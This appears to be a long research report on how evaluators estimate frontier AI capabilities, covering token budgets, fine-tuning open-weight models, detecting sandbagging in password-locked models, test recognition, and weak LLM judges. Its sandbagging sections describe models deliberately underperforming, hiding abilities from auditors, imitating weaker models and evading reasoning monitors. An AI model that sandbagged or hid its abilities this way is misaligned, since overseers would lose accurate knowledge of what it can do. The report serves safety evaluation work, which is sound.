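| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains on both software benchmarks as modest. That description is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, but the TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, each worth about 8 percentage points.

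These scores count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Someone trying to break into a computer gets this feedback automatically, but an ordinary person asking an expert-level question usually doesn't, so the 25-point gain is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to that person.

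The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the token budget. Using ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because each attempt ran out of tokens too early.

### Whether the curve has flattened

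An evaluator can plot the score against the budget to see whether more effort is still helping. Suppose a system solves 20% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens per task, 35% with a million and 45% with 10 million. These results don't establish that the curve will level off slightly above 45%, even though the gain has shrunk from 15 points to 10. The table shows three ways the curve could continue, all of which fit the results so far.

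| Tokens per task | Each gain is 5 points smaller than the last | Each gain is a third smaller than the last | Each gain stays at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| No limit | 50% | 65% | 100% |

The results show that the system can solve 45% of these tasks with 10 million tokens each, but not how many it could eventually solve with more. The same three scores are compatible with eventual limits of 50%, 65% and 100%. Another tenfold increase in tokens would hardly settle which limit is right. On a test of 100 tasks, the evaluator would expect the system to solve about 5, 7 or 10 new ones, depending on the limit, and chance could easily obscure those differences.

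It is also hard to verify that a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, which is 0.3 points for the doubling. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, a curve with one new success in that doubling counts as flat, and a curve with two counts as still rising. Even with no new successes in the 500 attempts, the true rise could still be as much as 0.6 points by the 3/n rule, or 2 points per tenfold increase, and that assumes the attempts are independent.

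A curve may also flatten because of how the system uses its budget. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided a large budget among ten attempts and kept the best answer, the share of conversations with an above-median score rose from 50% to 78%. Someone without the marking scheme would need another way to find the best answer, though a small pilot suggested that a language model could often pick it out.

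*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has. METR ran a similar check on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, and found that those beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. A larger token budget alone would therefore probably not have changed the result much, but better scaffolding or further training might have.

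### Training the model further

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then train the model further, so a test of the published version may not show what the model could do after more training.

OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an outsider who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

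Retraining raised the model's biology scores substantially on some tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one test, the original model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on average across four outside tests. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model brought no further improvement.

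The cybersecurity scores hardly changed. After training on 264 easier exercises, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four points. In simulated networks, every version failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so few easy improvements were left.

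Repeated attempts would help more. Wallace and colleagues extended the curve of success against the number of attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level set at least once. That many tries might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

Wei and colleagues got a much larger improvement for much less money. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that solved 58% of 36 high-school-level exercises in a single attempt. With eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, they raised this to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. The most effective method was to have the model revise its instructions after each failure and try again.

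The two results differ largely because the models had different starting points. Wei and colleagues compared several attempts with one, while OpenAI's exercise scores already allowed for twelve attempts. Wei and colleagues also used easier exercises and a weaker model. The cost of an intervention is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A few dollars can greatly improve a model that nobody has tuned for the task, but a large budget may add little if the developer has already done most of the work.

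### From a measured gap to a ceiling

OpenAI used its experiment to support a claim about the most its model could do. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after thorough further training with OpenAI's own tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data were limited, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

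Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to check whether the elicitation was as good as possible. Testing the component skills of a dangerous task doesn't solve the problem, because a system that narrowly fails at each might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. They think any method that infers capability from observed behaviour has this limit, so more thorough testing would not remove it.

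Their argument is sound if a ceiling has to cover everything a system could do under the best conditions anyone could ever give it. But someone deciding whether to release a model may need only the narrower claim that no outsider with a given budget could get the model to do a particular thing before a given date. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle support such a claim if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. They think current evaluations fall well short of this, and that evaluators who could outdo amateurs might not outdo a state.

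Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how an evaluator can compare the labour and skills of a red team, which tries to get the most out of the model, with those of the attackers it stands in for. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents. No red team can stand in for the whole research community, whose methods keep improving, so the evaluator has to repeat the test as new methods appear. Repeating the test works if the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result.

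OpenAI's estimate of the most gpt-oss could be trained to do becomes less reliable as training methods improve. In August 2025, its researchers probably had better training tools than nearly any outsider. But anyone can keep a copy of the weights and apply later methods to it, and although OpenAI can repeat its test, it can't recall the model. Its other argument for release is less affected by this problem. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and new methods would presumably improve that model too. OpenAI had not retrained the competing models, so it may even have underestimated them.

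In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. The upper end of the range gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short a time horizon for an AI system to speed up AI research tenfold or survive independently of humans. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not verify, including that the company had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance.

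Even an upper limit for a specific date depends on the test. Two months later, testing the same model, GPT-5, on a larger set of tasks raised METR's estimate of its time horizon by 55%. The same percentage increase would have raised METR's worst case to about 21 hours.

Evaluators can allow for such surprises with a safety margin. METR (2024) recommends one that covers improvements a developer might make before the next evaluation, or that outsiders might make with stolen weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar answer to Barnett and Thiergart, which is to treat results as lower bounds and make decisions with a conservative margin. Evaluators can use experiments on effort to set the size of the margin. For instance, an evaluator who used only 2.5 million tokens per task on AISI's cyber tests would have to multiply the strongest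 models' horizon by seven to allow for someone using 50 million. But a margin based on past gains may still be too small. Before Project Naptime showed that GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% needed a 14-fold margin, few evaluators would have chosen one that large.

METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests having a second team try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how much effort is enough as an open question, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. The cautious choice would be to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably wasteful.

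A comparison with attackers also covers only what people can get a system to do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had drawn out, so even a red team stronger than every attacker would not establish the most that the system could do.

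## Models trained to hide an ability

Better scaffolding or a larger budget can narrow the elicitation gap if the model is trying to succeed. A sandbagging model, which underperforms on purpose, may keep doing so however large the budget. Someone might train a model to sandbag to get it past a safety test. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only teaching the model not to show it. Or the model might sandbag because a low score would serve its own goals.

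To study how to detect hidden abilities, researchers need models they know are hiding one. They usually make these by password-locking, which means training a capable model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a particular password. They can use the password to measure what the model can do, then check whether someone without it would find out.

### The auditing game

In December 2025, AISI published the results of a contest between two teams of three or four people (Taylor et al.). The contest had two games, each with five models. In each game, the red team made two of the models underperform on at least one test, and the blue team had to identify them. Each underperforming model had a password and had to score at least 10 points higher on some test when given it. The other three models were honest, and each could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

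The first game was a practice round with simple models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest models.

In the second game, the red team tried hard to win. It trained its locked models to imitate a real weaker model and gave some models odd but harmless habits. The blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

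| Model | What it was | Before training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on security exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model. It got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues call these results worse than chance, but five models are too few to show that. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. The rules also rewarded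 extreme probabilities, so the team probably overstated its confidence.

Even the blue team's correct verdict on Oak was based mainly on the wrong test. The team was 92% confident that Oak was underperforming on a set of reasoning puzzles, although it was hiding nothing there, and 75% confident about the security exercises, the test on which Oak was actually hiding its ability.

### What the blue team tried

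The blue team misjudged both guilty and honest models when it read their transcripts. It found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of Cedar, a guilty model. It suspected Yew, an honest one, partly because Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was the same small model the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook honest failures for deliberate ones. An AI agent that helped read the transcripts even flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on graduate-level science as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong.

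The blue team also looked for prompts that produced surprisingly large gains. It tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Cedar gained less than Yew. Each honest model responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to the size of a normal gain.

Linear probes were more promising. A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. The blue team fitted probes to distinguish a model pretending to be honest from one pretending to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But double negatives also raised the scores, which caused false alarms on Baobab, and the probes never detected what Oak was hiding. The team wasn't sure what the probes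 were measuring, so it gave the results little weight.

The blue team finally exposed Cedar by training it. For each test, the team took one transcript in which a stronger model had solved a problem, trained the suspected model on it repeatedly, and ran the test again. One worked answer can't teach a model graduate-level science, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose by about as much as it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the security exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that Oak would have gained about 35 points on them, which would probably have exposed it.

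But honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team continued to accuse it. The trusted reference gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The gains also overstated how much a model had been hiding, since Oak's password raised its score on the security exercises by only 13 points. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself. The best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the original even if the model hasn't improved.

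These false alarms matter less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because it makes no difference to her whether training unlocked an ability or taught it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training for removing sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging. The training has to be on the right task, though. Training Cedar on a science answer raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points, but Oak gained nothing on them from training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered no hidden ability in either one.

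The game can't provide a detection rate, because it had only ten models and one blue team, and both locked models in the second game came from the same original. The researchers tried more methods afterwards, but by then they knew which models had been trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues also warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, which might perform well whenever they suspected they were in training and underperform again later. Such models might also be easier to catch, because they would have to reason about when and how to fail, and a monitor could read that reasoning, whereas training had made underperformance automatic in the locked models.

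The blue team's demonstrations came from a stronger model, but no such model will exist if the suspect is the strongest yet. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* therefore tested supervisors that couldn't fully check the suspect's work. Training the suspect on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning reliably brought out its hidden ability in mathematics, science and programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the tasks were short, and the method works only if the model can't tell training from deployment.

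### Recovering the ability from inside

Instead of training a model, an evaluator with access to its internals can edit its activations while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the activations of locked models on about 40 questions, with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. In about five of each model's layers, they then replaced the activation h with

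h − (h·v)v + t\*v,

where h·v is the position of h along that direction and t\* is its average position with the password. The edit gives this one coordinate its honest value and leaves everything else unchanged.

Across eleven locked models, the edit recovered 94 to 101% of the difference between the locked and unlocked scores. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered 90 to 103%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered 0 to 3%. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the coordinate about 60% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. This may explain why weaker edits had failed in earlier work.

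When the edit used a direction found with school science questions, it also brought out hidden answers about hazardous biology. But a direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model trained to underperform.

An auditor without the password would do much worse than these figures suggest, because Le and colleagues used it to find the honest values. When they avoided using the password, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden ability. All the methods also struggled with circuit-broken models, which had received extra training that disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. The edit made these models' scores slightly worse (a recovery of −11%), and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The models still had the ability, since the password restored it almost completely.

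Fine-tuning can also fail to remove an ordinary password lock. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) adjusted attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. They chose the heads whose links with related heads weakened most when the model was sandbagging. The table gives the accuracy of two password-locked versions of Mistral after various attempts to unlock them.

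| Method | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Here the simplest method did as well as the most elaborate one, and an evaluator who had relied on fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both models. Results for the base version also varied between fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The methods ranked differently when Niyigaba and colleagues only told a larger Mistral model to underperform. Fine-tuning raised its score on academic questions from 24% to 68%, while five worked examples lowered it to 16%. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model is hiding its ability should therefore try several methods.

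### Whether deployed models recognise tests

Locked models show that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is. A deployed model that sandbagged only on tests would have to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each closed developer scored higher than its predecessors.

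A model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes. If its ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, it could spot about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real conversations for tests. If it hid an ability whenever it suspected a test, it would reveal the ability in about a fifth of tests and withhold it in about a fifth of real conversations. A model that hid the ability from everyone would not reveal it in tests and would not need to recognise them.

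These models were answering a direct question, so their answers don't show whether they reason about tests without being asked. They may still represent the difference between test and deployment prompts internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour. Some evaluators are more cautious, and one declined to assess a frontier model's alignment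 because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

There is less evidence about underperformance itself. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is good evidence against clumsy sandbagging but weaker evidence against skilful imitation, because the blue team also found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

A low score can also come from a developer's safeguards rather than the model's own choices. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards interfered with outside tests of Claude Fable 5. Depending on the software, a flagged prompt produced either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who didn't check the logs could have attributed the older model's answers to Fable 5.

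### Why failures cannot settle the matter

Sometimes a score alone is enough to show that a model is sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A model that scores 10 is almost certainly recognising right answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this check from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect faked impairments. But when small models in the study were told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this check would miss them.

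A strong system that exactly imitated a weak one would leave no such clue. Suppose a strong system does this throughout the test with probability h, and let D be everything the evaluator observes. Then

P(D | strong) = h × P(D | weak) + (1 − h) × P(D | strong, not imitating) ≥ h × P(D | weak),

so P(D | strong) / P(D | weak) ≥ h.

The likelihood ratio can't fall below h, so the odds that the system is strong can't fall below h times their starting value. This holds for any number of failures, and for transcripts as well as scores.

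If h = 0.2, and a strong system normally passes the item 90% of the time and a weak one 30%, the likelihood ratio after n failures is 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/7)ⁿ. The table shows how this affects an evaluator who starts at even odds.

| Failures in a row | Chance the system is strong if it never imitates | Chance the system is strong if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 17.8% |
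| 3 | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| 10 | under 0.000001% | 16.7% |

After the third failure, further testing of this kind is almost useless, because a single decision to imitate a weak system would explain all the failures. A strong system that decided separately on each item whether to try would be easier to detect, because it would pass more items than a weak one.

Passes remain strong evidence of ability. With h = 0.2, n passes multiply the odds that a system is strong by 0.2 + 0.8 × 3ⁿ. This is only about a fifth less than 3ⁿ, the factor if strong systems never imitated weak ones.

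To get from even odds to below 1%, the evaluator needs h to be about 1% or less. She can't learn h from the answers, because an imitator and a weak system give the same ones. She has to estimate it from other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model.

### What the evaluator cannot distinguish

The bound assumes that a strong system could imitate a weak one exactly. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, works out when this is possible. The theory describes each agent, whether evaluator or test-taker, by its partition, which groups together the inputs the agent can't tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

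The theory's axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives, so if two inputs look the same to an agent, it must give both the same reply.

Mahran illustrates the theory with worked solutions to problems. The reasoning in each solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls the echo test, she sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to her as the one she sent. Consider three test-takers:

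- One reads both the reasoning and the answer. It always replies with a valid solution that has the same final answer, and passes all 20 times.
- Another reads only the final answer, like the evaluator. It gives exactly the same 20 replies.
- A third also reads only the final answer but mistakes 8 for 3. It gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8. No reply can match both, so it must fail on one of them.

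The general proof uses the same reasoning. A test-taker that can make every distinction the evaluator makes can work out which of her groups an input belongs to and reply with a standard member of that group, so it can pass as her equal. A test-taker that misses one of her distinctions can't, because it must give the same reply to two inputs that need different ones.

A pass shows that the test-taker makes every distinction the evaluator makes, but not whether it makes others. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the test-taker makes, provided that every input has an acceptable reply.

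Failing a test doesn't show the limit of a model's ability, because a capable model can fail on purpose. If the evaluator treats failure on the echo test as a sign of hiding, she will wrongly accuse every model that is really weaker than she is, and clear a model that perfectly imitates one as capable as she is. The blue team made a similar mistake when it gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging and Cedar a 25% chance.

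Adding a second evaluator that reads the reasoning but not the answer helps only partly. Together, the two evaluators can tell all 20 solutions apart, so a test-taker that passes must also be able to read the reasoning. But if the first test-taker keeps replying with valid solutions, it will fail on the ten flawed ones, just like the test-taker that can't read reasoning, and the evaluators still can't tell which test-taker they are testing.

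These results depend on several conditions:

- **No memory between questions.** The axiom requires the same input to get the same reply every time. An evaluator can usually prevent a chatbot from carrying anything over by starting a new conversation for each question, but an agent that keeps notes breaks this condition.
- **No uncontrolled randomness.** A coarse test-taker that replies at random could get lucky. If its reply matches the first of two confused inputs with probability p, it matches the second with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore passes both with probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input ten times, the chance of passing every time is below one in a million.
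- **Exhaustive testing.** The evaluator has to try both of the inputs that the test-taker confuses. As with rare triggers, a limited test may miss them.
- **Enough knowledge to imitate.** The proof shows that a suitable set of replies exists. A real model would also have to be able to compute them and know how its target behaves.

The theory is also about distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for competence. A program that copies its input passes every echo test but can't solve anything. Mahran therefore doesn't supply a value for h. The theory shows only that if one model is at least as sharp as another, its behaviour can't rule out that it is imitating the other.

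### What access to the weights changes

A model that exactly imitates a weak one may stop hiding its ability once someone fine-tunes it or adds noise to it. Mahran suggests that noise could destroy the mechanism for hiding before it destroys the ability. In earlier experiments that Mahran reviews, noise raised the scores of models told to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and test. But noise had little effect on the locked models in the study by Le and colleagues, so the mechanism for hiding isn't always more fragile than the ability.

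Probes have the same limit as other evaluators. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations must differ, but matching readings don't rule out a difference that the probe can't detect.

An evaluator without the weights can look for evidence that the model doesn't control, such as a system log. Written reasoning is less dependable because the model produces it. Mahran cites an experiment in which Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel told models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor missed 2 to 6% of successful attempts when the models didn't know they were being monitored and 16 to 36% when they did.

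A method that exposes imitators lowers the limit set by h, which additional failures can't do. Suppose h = 0.2 and an evaluator starts at even odds that a system is strong. If she is an outsider who can only send questions to a closed model, she can't get the chance that it is strong below 17%, however many she asks. If she can fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning would expose 90% of imitators, a strong system would still look weak afterward with probability 0.02, and she could get the chance down to about 2%. But she would have to estimate the 90% from models that researchers had themselves locked, and fine-tuning recovered little from the circuit-broken ones.

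## A judge no more accurate than the model it grades

A weak judge may give good answers the wrong marks. This differs from sandbagging, in which the model gives worse answers than it could. Evaluators often use a language model as the judge because experts are slow and expensive, but if the system being tested is the strongest yet, any other model they choose will be weaker. The earlier calculations of how a judge's errors weaken the evidence assumed that the judge errs equally often with strong and weak systems. If it doesn't, it can rank two systems in the wrong order, however many questions they answer.

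### How the order reverses

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions but no answer key, so the evaluator marks each answer by comparing it with a judge's answer. The judge is right on 80 questions. Models A and B are both right on those 80, and of the other 20, A is right on five and B on fifteen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 80 | 80 |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5 | 15 |
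| Model and judge both wrong | 15 | 5 |
| True score | 85% | 95% |
| Score against the judge's answers | 95% | 85% |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when a model and the judge are both wrong, their answers match and the model is marked correct. B therefore loses a mark on every question that it gets right and A gets wrong, and a perfect model would score only 80%.

If the questions have more than two options, two wrong answers can differ, so the gap narrows but doesn't close. If A and B each gave the judge's wrong answer in a third of the cases where model and judge were both wrong, A would score 85% and B about 82%.

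*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the judge's ranking of models is always reversed on yes/no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the paper cites earlier work showing that a better classifier is mostly right where a worse one is. Dorner and colleagues also ranked the top ten models from a public leaderboard by scoring their answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against Llama-3-70B's answers, which were 79% accurate. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

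A much less accurate judge can do better if its errors are unrelated to the models' errors. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, it ranked the models almost perfectly. In the yes/no example, a judge that was right on a random 60% of questions would give A 57% and B 59%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, and an evaluator would need about 70 times as many independent questions to detect it.

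### What agreement with experts leaves open

Evaluators often justify using a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. In the example, the judge's marks are correct for 80% of A's answers and 80% of B's. But for A, 15 of the 20 errors are wrong answers that the judge accepted and 5 are right answers that it rejected, so A's score is 10 points too high. For B, the split is reversed, so its score is 10 points too low.

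A judge that agrees with experts a share g of the time can misstate a model's score by as much as 1 − g in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − g). The judges used for MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, agreed with experts 85% of the time, so two models' true scores would have to differ by more than 30 points. The best models often differ by only a point or two, and Dorner and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing their order would take agreement above 99% for every model.

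A judge can also agree with experts most of the time without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and the judge accepts a random 95% of its answers without reading them. The judge's marks will match the experts' 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and its average will be exactly right, but the marks contain no information about which answers are correct. Balanced agreement reveals this problem. It is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For this judge it is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

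### Subtracting the judge's bias

An evaluator can correct the judge's average if experts mark some of the answers too. The method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, works as follows:

1. The judge marks a large number of the model's answers.
2. Experts mark a small random sample of other answers from the same model, and the judge marks that sample too.
3. The evaluator subtracts the experts' average on the small sample from the judge's. The difference is the judge's estimated bias.
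4. She subtracts this bias from the judge's average on the large set.

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 answers from model B. On a sample of 200, the judge accepts 170 and the experts accept 190. The judge's bias is −10 points, and subtracting it from 85% gives a corrected score of 95%. The corrected estimator described earlier, which predicts a benchmark score from a few questions, uses the same subtraction with a regression in place of the judge.

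The correction removes the bias on average, whatever the judge's faults, but it can make the estimate less precise. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 points if the evaluator had used only the experts' 200 marks.

She can avoid this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample).

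With w = 1 this is the full correction, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between the true marks and the judge's marks. If the judge marks a very large number of answers and the evaluator uses the best weight, the variance falls to 1 − r² times what the experts' marks alone would give. Each expert mark is then worth

1 / (1 − r²)

marks. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 expert marks worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with random samples of pass/fail marks, unless it also models how the scores depend on the question.

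For models A and B, r is about −0.1, so even 10,000 marks from the judge would make 200 expert marks only as useful as 202. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes/no questions, if the model is right wherever the judge is, a judge that is right more than half the time can increase the value of expert marks by at most 12.5%.

### Why the limit is a factor of two

That case is unusually bad because the judge never catches a mistake. Dorner and colleagues' main result is that any judge whose marks are wrong at least as often as the model's answers can at most double the value of the expert marks.

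In a short version of the argument, the model is right a fraction b of the time, where b is at least one half. The judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model is.

1. An evaluator who assumes that every answer is right will be wrong 1 − b of the time. She would do no better by following the judge, contradicting it or assuming that every answer is wrong. No way of guessing from the judge's mark is therefore wrong less than 1 − b of the time.
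2. Divide the answers into those the judge accepted and those it rejected. If a share c of one group is right, the best single guess for that group is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The variance of the true marks in the group is c(1 − c), which is at least half that probability.
3. Averaged over both groups, the variance left after seeing the judge's marks is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
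4. The total variance of the true marks is b(1 − b), so the share left is at least 1/(2b). The share removed is r², so r² is at most 1 − 1/(2b).

Since b can't exceed 1, r² can't exceed one half. The formula also shows that the judge can raise the value of each expert mark by a factor of at most 2b, which is less than two for any model that makes mistakes. In the earlier example, detecting a 3-point gap between two systems near 80% took about 2,800 independent questions per system. If experts mark those questions, a judge no more accurate than the systems could at best reduce the number of expert marks needed to about 1,750 per system.

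Whether a judge reaches the limit depends on which errors it makes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. That judge's marks make the expert marks 1.8 times as valuable. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but its marks would add no value to the experts' marks.

The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, Dorner and colleagues put the limit at 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the model's errors could reduce the number of expert marks needed by up to a factor of 20. A judge can be this much more accurate than even the strongest models if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with proofs that a computer can verify.

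### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues calculated r from existing results to find the largest saving any such correction could have achieved. On MMLU, the saving was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B.

On MT-Bench, they took six models and compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers with the majority choices of experts. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

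They also looked for ways around the limit, such as having the judge report how probable it considers the model's answer instead of a pass or fail. When Llama-3.1-405B judged this way on MMLU, the savings always increased. The savings factor was still below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, but slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy was 5% lower than the judge's.

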